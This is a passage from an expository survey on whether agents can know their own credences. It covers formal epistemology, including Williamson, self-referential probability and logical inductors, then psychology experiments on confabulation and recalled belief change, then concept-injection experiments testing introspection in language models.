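Failures of introspection can therefore last if the link between credence and action is noisy. Zollman and Dorst describe a model from cognitive science in which a person with credence t in a proposition mentally samples possibilities, each with probability t of being one where the proposition is true. She then acts as if her credence were the proportion of her sample in which it is true. If her credence is 0.60 and she draws five samples, the proposition will be true in two or fewer of them about 32 percent of the time, and she will then act as if her credence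 were 0.40 or lower. So even after she sees herself refuse an even-money bet on the proposition, she can't be sure that her credence is below 0.50.

Noise also undermines the test, since an agent who sometimes refuses bets at random never faces a guaranteed loss. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in both heads and tails would lose money on average, but no bookie could be sure of beating her. Zollman and Dorst consider running the test on the underlying credences as if there were no noise, but they do not settle how much the bookie and the agent may then learn from her actions. They conclude that if everyone knows the agent acts reliably on her credences, there is strong pressure to satisfy Reflection, and any violation will be brief. Otherwise, violations can persist and may even be rational.

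### Williamson's argument

The best-known argument for expecting failures of introspection comes from Timothy Williamson's 2000 book *Knowledge and Its Limits*. A person feels freezing cold at dawn and warms up slowly until she feels hot at noon. All morning she considers whether she feels cold. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know it. Then at dawn she knows that she feels cold.

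A millisecond later she feels almost exactly the same and is almost as confident that she feels cold. If she no longer felt cold, this confidence would be misplaced, and her nearly identical confidence a millisecond earlier would have been too unreliable to count as knowledge. So if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next. By the initial supposition, she is then in a position to know that too. Repeating this step implies that she feels cold at noon, which is false. Williamson concludes that she sometimes feels cold without being in a position to know it. He thinks the same holds for nearly every condition that people can gradually enter or leave.

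Credences can also drift. Suppose a witness's confidence that the getaway car was blue sinks from 0.90 to 0.10 over several hours. By the same reasoning, at some moments it is above 0.50 but she is not in a position to know that it is. The introspection axiom requires even more, that she be certain of the exact value. If a rational agent should be certain only of what she is in a position to know, we must reject the axiom.

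In the main reply, Selim Berker (2008) argues that Williamson's argument ignores a possible connection between feeling cold and believing that one feels cold. If feeling cold partly consists in being disposed to believe that one feels cold, as constitutivists about introspection would say, then the belief and the feeling could end at the same instant. The belief would never be false, so nothing would make it unreliable just before it ended. Williamson's defenders answer that confidence fades gradually, and that human minds are too imprecise for confidence to follow the feeling so closely.

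This reply is less convincing for exact credences than for feeling cold, because people are vague about their own confidence. But the argument is about what an agent can know, and it doesn't follow that her reports are badly wrong. The witness could know at every moment that her credence is within 0.05 of a particular number, even though she can't tell exactly when it passes 0.50.

### Knowing a credence without knowing whether it is rational

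Even an agent who satisfied the introspection axiom might not know whether she had updated correctly. In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) imagines Jane, who has a credence of 0.50 in a hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that someone almost certainly put a drug called agnosticillin in her tea. The drug tends to make people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, and nobody can detect this effect by introspection. People can still tell what their credences are, so Jane knows that hers is 0.50. In fact there was no drug in the tea, and Jane is ideally rational.

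Carr thinks Jane should nevertheless be unsure whether 0.50 is the rational credence. Adjusting it wouldn't remove the doubt, and she has no more reason to think it too high than too low, so she leaves it alone. But she realizes that if her evidence had supported a credence of 0.70, the news about the drug would have given her no reason to change that either, and her credence should now be 0.70.

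Carr distinguishes this doubt from introspective uncertainty, uncertainty about what one's credences are or how one updates. Someone who knows both can still wonder which starting credences are rational, which updating rule is correct, or what her evidence is. Carr names Michael Titelbaum as a philosopher who denies that an ideally rational agent could be in this position.

It is also hard to reconcile with accuracy-first epistemology, which derives the rules of rationality from the aim of having credences close to the truth. An ideal agent who knows which rule best serves that aim could work out which credences the rule allows, so she would not have Jane's doubt. Carr attributes the conflict to how the approach represents an agent's options and argues that a different representation could at least allow for doubt about one's evidence.

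### Updating on the fact that one has learned something

Doubt about one's evidence affects how one should update. According to Carr, Schoenfield showed in 2017 that an agent who wants to maximize the expected accuracy of her credences should conditionalize on the proposition that the evidence she receives is her total evidence. This proposition may contain more information than the evidence itself, so conditionalizing on the evidence alone does not always maximize expected accuracy.

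The Monty Hall problem shows the difference. A game-show contestant picks door 1 of three. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it, choosing at random if there are two. Suppose he opens door 2. If the contestant conditionalizes on "the prize is not behind door 2", doors 1 and 3 each get 1/2. This is wrong, because contestants who switch win two-thirds of the time.

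She should conditionalize on "I have learned that the prize is not behind door 2". The probability of her learning this is 1/2 if the prize is behind door 1, 0 if it is behind door 2, and 1 if it is behind door 3. Her new credence in door 1 is therefore (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3, so she should switch.

In *Conditionalization and Total Knowledge*, Pratt-Hartmann uses this example to work out what the Dutch book argument for conditionalization assumes. To choose his bets, the bookie must know what the agent's credences will be if the proposition she learns is true. He can't infer them from "The prize is not behind door 2", because that could also be true if the host had opened door 3. The argument therefore requires a proposition that determines everything the agent knows.

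Pratt-Hartmann therefore considers an artificial agent that can represent the proposition "my total knowledge is P". By definition, this is true if the agent knows P and the only other facts it knows about the world follow from its knowing P. The definition doesn't mention what the agent knows about its own knowledge, but Pratt-Hartmann proves that the proposition settles this too. For every sentence in the agent's language, the proposition entails either that the agent knows the sentence or that it doesn't. This is surprising because two agents can in general know the same facts about the world but differ in what they know about their own knowledge.

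For such an agent, the Dutch book argument for conditionalizing on total knowledge is sound if the agent's credences depend only on what it knows. Pratt-Hartmann thinks this is almost certainly true of machines with digital inputs, though philosophers widely reject it for people. The result is also limited because some consistent states of knowledge have no total-knowledge proposition that describes them. When Pratt-Hartmann extends the result to knowledge that grows over time, he assumes that the agent never forgets and that its knowledge ends at some finite time. The underlying logic also requires that the agent always know what it knows and what it doesn't know. The non-introspective agent doesn't meet this condition, because she doesn't notice her own uncertainty about the coin.

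### A sentence about one's own credence

Self-reference is a problem even for a perfect reasoner, free of noise, drift and forgetting. Let S be the sentence "My credence in S is below 1/2". Suppose an agent has coherent credences, satisfies the introspection axiom and has a definite credence in S.

1. If her credence in S is below 1/2, introspection makes her certain that it is. But this is exactly what S says, and a coherent agent gives equivalent sentences the same credence. So her credence in S is 1, which is not below 1/2.
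2. If her credence in S is 1/2 or more, introspection makes her certain that it is. This is what the negation of S says, so her credence in the negation is 1. Her credence in S is then 0, which is below 1/2.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such agent is possible. In 2013, Michael Caie used this conflict to argue against requiring credences to obey the probability axioms.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues against dismissing S as a trick and banning such sentences. A language that rules them out can't easily express ordinary claims such as "Annie is certain that Billy is uncertain about something", which generalize over everything Billy might believe. Self-reference can also arise by accident, as when a politician says, "I don't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today", without knowing that he will be the next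 Prime Minister.

Caie also argued that the Dutch book argument needs changing for such sentences. An agent's credence in S affects whether S is true, so he thinks the agent should consider only the payoffs that would be possible if she adopted that credence. Campbell-Moore shows in her 2016 thesis, *Self-referential probability*, that this change, together with a similar one to the argument from accuracy, would rationally require an agent to be incoherent, to have negative credences and to fail to be introspective. She recommends rejecting both changes, and suggests that agents should not bet with their credences in such cases.

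Her solution in the 2015 paper adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which deals with the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") by evaluating sentences in stages. Sentences like S never receive a definite evaluation, and their probability may be a range of values. She then restates introspection so that an agent must be certain of a claim about its own credence only if that claim counts as true in Kripke's sense. This makes the principle consistent, but the agent no longer has a single credence in every sentence.

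### Certain to any margin, but not exactly

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept single credences and the probability axioms, and weakened introspection instead. They proved their result at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with AI safety, which published *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* to announce it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post by one of the four, states the weakened principle. For all numbers a and b,

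if a < C(q) < b, then C(a < C(q) < b) = 1.

If an agent's credence lies strictly between two numbers, she is certain that it does. An agent with a credence of 0.70 is certain that it lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but she need not be certain that it is exactly 0.70.

This is enough to avoid the contradiction. If her credence in S were below 1/2, the principle would make her certain that it was, so her credence in S would have to be 1. If it were above 1/2, she would be certain of that, so her credence in S would have to be 0. Her credence must therefore be 1/2, and the principle does not require her to be certain that it is exactly 1/2. She is certain that it lies within any margin of 1/2, however small, but has a credence of only 1/2 that it is below 1/2. Since it is in fact exactly 1/2, S is false, but she can't tell.

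The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such credences exist, but it doesn't show how to compute them. The result also concerns credences at a single time, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent knows how its credences changed. Campbell-Moore points out another drawback, which is that an agent in this construction can be certain that some natural number has a certain property while giving credence 0, for every n, to the claim that one of the first n natural numbers has it.

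### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. For example, an agent with limited computing time can be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, but a perfectly coherent agent can't, because the answer follows from arithmetic. The theory therefore covers changes in confidence that come from thinking alone, which standard conditionalization leaves out.

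Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's credences on each day as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient, roughly, if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. This demands less than avoiding every Dutch book, since the agent only needs to withstand efficient strategies.

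Their introspection theorem, Theorem 4.11.1, is about a series of sentences, one for each day, that an efficient program can write out. It also takes a lower limit a and an upper limit b for each day, which may depend on the market's prices. For any efficiently computable series of margins d that shrinks toward zero, there is a series of errors e that also shrinks toward zero, such that on every day:

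- If the agent's credence in the day's sentence lies between a + d and b − d, its credence in the statement "my credence in this sentence is between a and b" is above 1 − e.
- If its credence in the day's sentence is at or below a − d, or at or above b + d, its credence in that statement is below e.

Suppose the limits are 0.60 and 0.70 and the day's margin is 0.01. If the agent's credence is 0.65, it is nearly certain that its credence is between the limits, and if its credence is 0.75, it is nearly certain that its credence is outside them. If its credence is 0.605, the theorem doesn't guarantee near-certainty either way, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of a limit.

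This gap lets the agent handle self-reference. For each day, one can write a sentence stating that the agent's credence in that very sentence will be below 1/2 on that day. If the credence, which is also the sentence's price, were clearly below 1/2, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent's credence in these sentences approaches 1/2. Eventually it is so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

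Logical inductors also come to satisfy an approximate form of Reflection. Theorem 4.12.2 shows that, as the days go on, the agent's credence in the day's sentence approaches its current estimate of the credence it will have in that sentence on some later day. The self-trust theorem, 4.12.4, shows roughly that if the agent supposes it will later have a credence above 0.95 in a sentence, its credence in the sentence under that supposition is at least about 0.95, even if it now finds the sentence unlikely.

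An agent would be wrong to trust its future credences without restriction. For example, a sentence might say "my credence in this sentence tomorrow will be below 1/2". If the agent supposes that tomorrow's credence will be 1/2 or more, it should conclude that the sentence is false, however confident in the sentence it will be tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition that the future credence is above 0.95 with one that takes effect gradually as the credence passes that threshold. The agent can then trust its future self in general while still expecting to outperform it on paradoxical sentences.

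All these guarantees concern the long run. On a given day, the agent may not yet have learned how a particular statement about its credences relates to them. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how fast it learns are poor, and they describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The theorems apply only to systems that meet the trading criterion, so they don't imply that a trained language model knows its own credences. Even for a logical inductor, the introspection theorem guarantees accurate beliefs about what its credences are, not about which computation or evidence produced them.

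## Experiments on people's knowledge of how their beliefs changed

Formal results show what an agent could know about its own credences, but finding out how much people know about their own minds takes experiments. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the still influential claim that people are largely unaware of what causes their choices. They argued that people explain their choices as an onlooker would, by applying general theories about why anyone would act that way. If the same is true of beliefs, the mechanic who cites the lamp is relying on the common-sense theory that warning lamps make mechanics surer of a fault, and she would cite the lamp even if the owner had convinced her.

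Psychologists still disagree about how much people know about their own decision processes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) write in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 claim encouraged "nudges", policies that change how options are presented instead of helping people control how they choose. Clinical psychologists kept assuming that people can become aware of the processes behind their bad decisions, and many effective therapies rely on this. Direct tests gave mixed results. Morris and colleagues think that much of the work from the 1970s and 1980s, including Nisbett and Wilson's, wrongly assumed that everyone decides by weighing all the features of each option. Many people use shortcuts, so these studies probably misjudged how much participants knew.

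People may wrongly report how their own minds changed because they have forgotten or because they never had access to the answer. If the mechanic can't say how sure she was last month, she may have known at the time and forgotten, but she may never have known whether the lamp or the owner convinced her. What an experiment measures also matters, because many studies ask about choices or attitudes, which include how someone feels about a thing, rather than credences.

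### Remembering an earlier belief

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked American students to rate their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"), with 5 for unsure. Only those who answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 could take part in the experiment 7 to 11 weeks later. Each of the 128 participants read a text of about 1,900 words that used research findings to argue for one side, chosen at random. After some tests of memory and comprehension, they rated their belief again and handed in the sheet. They then tried to reproduce their rating from the start of the semester.

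In a second experiment, 6 to 10 weeks after the first rating, 117 students read on paper and could take notes. The table shows the average ratings. Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' scores, so a low number means a firm belief on either side.

| | First rating | Rating after reading | First rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
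| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read an opposing text shifted their views by almost 1.8 points, but they remembered starting only 0.44 points from their new position, about a quarter of the real distance. Someone who underestimates the shift this much will tend to conclude that the text contained only weak evidence, because it seems to have hardly affected her.

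Some of the error probably didn't come from students changing their minds. Wolfe and Williams selected students with extreme first answers, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Even students who read a text that agreed with them remembered their first rating as milder than it was, by 0.42 points in both experiments. If students would make that much error without much persuasion, reading the opposing text added about 0.9 points.

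The students whose beliefs had changed most made the largest errors in recalling what they used to believe. Once Wolfe and Williams took this into account, the text a student had read made no further difference. Students who remembered or understood the text better were no better at recalling their earlier beliefs.

One explanation, proposed by the psychologist Michael Ross in 1989, is that people work out their past views from their present ones. They start with what they think now and apply a theory about whether such views usually change. If they assume that their views are stable, they will "remember" always having held their present view. Ross applied this to a 1973 experiment in which high school students discussed bussing for racial integration in small groups. A member of each group, working for the researchers, argued against the view that the others shared. The students shifted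 toward his position, and they recalled views closer to their new ones than to those they had originally reported. Another possibility is that when people try to remember what they thought before reading a text, the text is the first thing that comes to mind.

Neither experiment shows whether people forgot that their beliefs had changed or were never aware of it. The students had weeks to forget their first answers, and Wolfe and Williams acknowledge that some may have made up an opinion when first asked, which would have left them little to remember. A student could have been fully aware of changing her mind while reading and still have failed this test. The students rated how far they believed a proposition, which comes close to measuring cred

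ences, but a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

### Saying how much one's view changed

People who are asked directly whether they changed their minds still have to compare their present view with a past one, so the problem remains. Wolfe and Williams suspect that this has misled researchers studying attitude polarization, the claim that people become more extreme after reading arguments on both sides of an issue. Most of the evidence for polarization comes from people's own reports of how they changed, but studies that compare ratings from before and after reading tend not to find it.

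People may also exaggerate how much they changed. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against four underage women made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, think these 29 percent meant that they supported Moore anyway. Answering a different question from the one asked is called response substitution.

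Graham and Coppock tested this by letting some people state their position before asking how it had changed. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* later corrected several figures but none of the conclusions. Stating a position first reduced the share who reported any change by 13.5 percentage points among Democrats and 7.9 points among Republicans. The reduction was only 2.2 points (standard error 6.2) among independents, who may have had less of a position to express.

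Graham and Coppock propose asking a counterfactual question instead of asking people how their views changed. The interviewer reminds people of some information, asks for their present view, and then asks what they would have answered if they had not known the information. The difference between the two answers is the effect that people believe the information had on them. In a survey of 4,034 Americans about the impeachment of Donald Trump, 72.1 percent thought they would have given exactly the same answer had they not known that he withheld military aid to Ukraine. Because the news was already widely known, nobody could check whether they were right or had assumed, as Ross would predict, that their views were stable.

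To test whether such answers are accurate, Graham and Coppock used information that few people had heard, such as a sexual harassment allegation against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. Some participants read a short profile that included the allegation and then answered the usual question about change. Of the Democrats, 86.8 percent said the allegation made them less likely to support him, while 56.8 percent of the Republicans said it made no difference. Judging by these answers, the allegation hurt Cornish mainly among Democrats.

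Other participants were randomly assigned to read the profile, half with the allegation and half without it. Comparing the two groups' average support for Cornish on a seven-point scale gives an unbiased estimate of the allegation's effect. The allegation lowered his support by 2.01 points among Republicans and had almost no effect among Democrats, perhaps because few of them would have supported him anyway. When the same participants imagined having read the other version, their answers implied a loss of 1.07 points among Republicans and 0.49 among Democrats. Republicans therefore underestimated the effect and Democrats overestimated it, but the implied loss was correctly larger among Republicans.

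Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans in this example answered the question about change on its own, but the pattern held more widely. Graham and Coppock tested ten pieces of information and analyzed Democrats and Republicans separately, which gave 20 comparisons. Answers to the question about change indicated the wrong direction of effect in 12 of them, and answers to the counterfactual question did so in 3. In two of those three, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one differed clearly from zero. The counterfactual answers still differed significantly from the experimental result in 6 of the 20 comparisons.

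Forgetting can't explain most of these errors, because people answered shortly after reading the information. But the errors don't show that people lack access to how their beliefs changed, because many who got the question about change wrong were using it to say something else. The counterfactual question is a better test of self-knowledge, but it often requires a prediction. Someone who learned of the allegation along with everything else about Cornish never had an opinion of him without it, so she has to predict what that opinion would have been. The experiment also measures only average effects, so it can't show whether any one person was right about herself.

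Most of these questions were about support for politicians and policies, but Graham and Coppock also asked how special counsel Robert Mueller's public comments the day before had affected people's belief that his report contained "undeniable proof" that Trump had personally conspired with Russian agents. Of the Democrats, 58.2 percent said the comments had made them more likely to believe this. The figure was 42.1 percent among Democrats who had first rated how likely the statement was to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100. So people also seem to use questions about changes in belief to say what they believe. For this question, the researchers had no randomized comparison to show how much the comments had changed anyone's mind. None of these studies shows whether a change was as large as the evidence called for, although researchers can look for excess movement in a series of stated probabilities.

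### Defending answers one never gave

It is hard to show that someone is wrong about her reasons, because others rarely know the real ones. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by having people explain choices they had not made. The researchers asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes showed them the rejected face as the one they had chosen. Participants often failed to notice and readily explained why they preferred it. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

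*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to political opinions. On a tablet, 140 people in Sweden rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning control of schools to the national government. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, after the tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the rest also explained why they held that view. Everyone could change an answer that seemed wrong.

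Participants corrected 134 of the 277 altered answers, or 48.4 percent, and accepted the rest. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. When they had accepted an altered answer, their new rating was on the opposite side of the scale from their original one 73 percent of the time after a few minutes and 41 percent after a week. For corrected and unaltered answers, this happened 10 to 12 percent of the time.

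Arguing for the false answer made the shift larger. Among participants who had only read out their answers, accepting an alteration rather than correcting it was associated with a shift of about 17 points toward the false answer. Among those who had also given reasons, the shift was almost 10 points larger. Both groups moved partway back over the following week.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the false feedback, because people accepted more alterations when they had been unsure of their view. Their average confidence was 56 out of 100 for the answers they accepted and 70 for those they corrected. It is fairer to compare all altered answers with all unaltered ones, since the tablet chose at random which to alter. By that measure, the false feedback moved opinions by 12.8 points after a few minutes and by about 4.6 after a week. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern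 in a second experiment with 232 people. Those with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but those more involved in politics did not.

The choice blindness experiment shows that people can give reasons for a view they never reported, and these can't have been the reasons for their original answers. However, it doesn't clearly separate lost memory from lack of access. Although only minutes passed before participants saw the altered answers, they had rated 12 proposals and may have forgotten where they put each mark. Some may also have trusted the tablet over their own memory.

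Earlier studies compared what people said about real and altered choices and found no differences in meaning or emotion. Strandberg and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that all introspective reports are confabulated. But the lack of a difference doesn't show this, because a person might report her real reasons when nobody has deceived her and invent equally convincing ones when someone has.

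The later shift in opinion is easier to interpret. Some participants ended up with a political view partly because a tablet had altered their answer. They didn't know about the alteration, so they couldn't have named it as a cause, and introspection wouldn't have revealed it. However, the study measured attitudes toward policies, such as who should run the schools, rather than credences in factual claims.

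### When people confabulate

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, gave participants much less time to forget. They also measured each choice without relying on what people said. Thirty participants looked at a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and chose which one to attend to. The two images pulsed in alternation, so a computer decoder could use electrical activity recorded from the scalp to estimate which one a person was attending to. In training trials, where the researchers told participants which image to attend to, the decoder was right 78.1 percent of the time.

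In the main experiment, each five-second trial ended with a half-second image of the object that the participant had supposedly attended to. The image matched the decoder's estimate in three quarters of the trials and showed the wrong object in the rest, which participants knew could happen. They then often had to report what they had really attended to and how confident they were. Their reports agreed with the decoder 71 percent of the time after true feedback and 57 percent after false feedback. Sixteen participants also did trials without feedback, and their accuracy there was between the two.

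So people used both their own information and the feedback. When the brain signal clearly favored one object, their reports were more accurate, whether the feedback was true or false. Rebouillat and colleagues suggest that people combine the two sources according to how reliable each is, much as they combine sight and touch.

When the feedback was true, confident reports agreed with the decoder more often than unconfident ones (80 percent versus 58 percent). After false feedback, confident reports agreed only 46 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for unconfident ones, so an outsider would have done worse by trusting the confident reports. People were most confident in their false reports when the brain signal had been weak and variable.

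Some of the apparent confabulations may have been accurate reports, because the decoder made errors. If it misclassified someone who was attending to the face, the feedback meant to be false showed a face and was therefore true. When she then confidently reported the face, the researchers counted her report as a confabulation. If the decoder was wrong in 22 percent of the main trials, as in training, and people reported correctly in all of those, about half of the apparent confabulations would be accurate reports. Rebouillat and colleagues checked whether the decoder's errors could explain the link with signal strength. In practice trials where they knew the right answer, the signal was no weaker when the decoder was wrong. This makes it less likely that decoder errors explain the whole pattern, but the true rate of confabulation remains uncertain.

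People reported their choice about half a second after making it, so this design comes closest to ruling out ordinary forgetting, though the false image might still have replaced a fresh memory. The choice was also trivial, and participants didn't have to give reasons for it. Their confidence ratings are graded beliefs about their own minds, specifically about what they had attended to rather than how sure they had been of anything.

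### Comparing people with informed observers

Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge when they asked people about a long series of choices and didn't deceive them. In two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another study, participants chose between real movies and later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterward, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and which shortcuts they had used. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, but they didn't know they would have to report it.

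To check these reports, the researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. A model gives the attributes the weights that best reproduce those choices. If someone nearly always chooses the larger home however bad its kitchen is, size gets a high weight and kitchen quality a low one. The models also allow for three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and considering which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40 percent of participants used none of these shortcuts.

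The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. The averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without the people who had used only one attribute, who had an easier task because they just had to name it. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. In the three studies, 35, 36 and 47 percent correctly reported their whole method, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

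The correlation surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 people in decision science, most of them academics, and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. They also predicted, on average, that 36 percent of participants would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

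People could have given accurate reports without introspection, by inferring the answers from their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and asked that observer to report the participant's weights and method. Only the observers earned more for being accurate. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, observers and participants should have been about equally accurate. Researchers now use the same kind of comparison to test language models' reports about themselves.

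The original participants' average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Participants were also 24 to 35 percent more likely to identify the right method, though on another measure of accuracy about the method, their advantage in the movie study was not statistically significant. For homes, observers were accurate enough to suggest that people could infer much of what they report about their choices, but inference from the choices alone doesn't explain the participants' advantage.

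That advantage might come from self-knowledge that doesn't require introspection. For example, someone who knows from years of apartment hunting that she hates small homes could report a high weight for size without any insight into how she made these 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because participants with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. They accept that these results don't rule the explanation out.

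The setting may also have made self-knowledge easier. A table lists every attribute, which is rare in real choices, and after 100 similar choices people may have settled on a simple rule. People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. No trait the researchers measured predicted accuracy, including how insightful people considered themselves.

Participants reported their weights only after making all their choices, so when they were wrong, the studies can't show whether they had forgotten or had never known. The studies also concern preferences, not credences. Someone who knows how much she values a good kitchen may not know how much a piece of evidence affected her confidence in a claim.

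Morris and colleagues suggest a stronger test using subtle visual cues, which can alter how people weigh attributes in ways that would be hard to predict. If people could report how such a cue had changed their choices, their reports would be hard to explain by their theories about themselves. This would also test whether people can detect a change in their weights, since the existing models assume that each person's weights stay the same throughout.

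## Experiments on language models' knowledge of their own states

Researchers can record a language model's activations and change them while it runs. Because they know what they changed, they can check the model's report against it. This comes close to setting a belief to a known strength and then asking the subject what she noticed, which no experimenter can do with a person. Morris and colleagues, who studied people, had to infer the truth from a long series of choices.

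### Four criteria for introspection

Many of these experiments build on Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that the AI company Anthropic made of its own Claude models. Lindsey counts a model's description of its state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It is grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
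3. The influence of the state is internal, so it doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
4. The description comes from a representation of the state itself, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation.

A language model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for such models, is accurate. But it probably learned the phrase in training and would use it without examining its own structure, so the description isn't grounded. A model that researchers have steered into an obsession with one topic might recognize the obsession after writing a few sentences about it. This would fail the third criterion, because anyone who read those sentences could recognize it too. The mechanic would also fail this criterion if she could learn her credences only from the bets she accepts.

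The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers push a model's activations toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that has become the most likely next word. The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have represented the fact that it had a thought about love. Lindsey doesn't claim to show directly that any model meets this criterion. The main experiment provides indirect evidence. In it, researchers ask the model whether it detects an unexpected thought, and making the word "love" more likely doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes".

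Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only a suitable causal chain from the state to what the report says about it. In their example, a model infers its own temperature setting from text it has just written. They count this as introspection, although it fails Lindsey's third criterion.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes how Song and colleagues replied to this example. They found that a model's reports of its temperature followed the style of the text. A model that had written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and one that had written a "factual" sentence reported a low one, across the range of settings they tried. A different model given the same prompt and text judged the temperature just as well. Critics therefore often require privileged access, meaning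 the report must use internal information that an observer of the same inputs and outputs lacks.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's main method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words leaves a pattern specific to bread.
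2. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. On an injection trial, the experimenter multiplies the bread pattern by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at that layer while the model processes the question and writes its answer. On a control trial, the experimenter adds nothing.
4. The model answers whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
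5. A second language model grades the answer. To count as a success, it must report the injection before mentioning the concept, and it must name the concept correctly.

Lindsey tried this with 50 words on nine Claude models. Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

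Lindsey tested whether injected patterns simply make a model more likely to say "yes". They did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no". Lindsey also tested whether the model might claim to detect a thought because doing so gives it an opening to mention the injected concept, such as bread. When told to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still reported injections on 18 percent of 50 trials.

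The model did much worse when it wasn't told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even in the successful trials, much of the wording may be confabulated. For instance, the model described one injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment could not confirm that description.

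Another of Lindsey's experiments tested reports about a past state, and it resembles studies of choice blindness in people. The experimenter showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called the word an accident. If the experimenter also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it gave a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern into the later question had no similar effect. The answer about intention therefore depended on earlier activations, as a report about an earlier credence would have to, but the model made up the reason it gave.

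Other researchers have repeated the detection experiment in open models, whose activations anyone can study. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't reliably identify what. When they name the wrong concept, it tends to be a common, concrete one.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a language model, then removed the injection before asking about it, so the conversation read the same whether or not there had been one. The model had to answer with the concept's number in a freshly shuffled list. A tendency to say words related to bread, for example, would not produce the right number, but the answers still carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. The researchers add that none of their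 results requires the model to represent its state as a state.

### How models detect an injection

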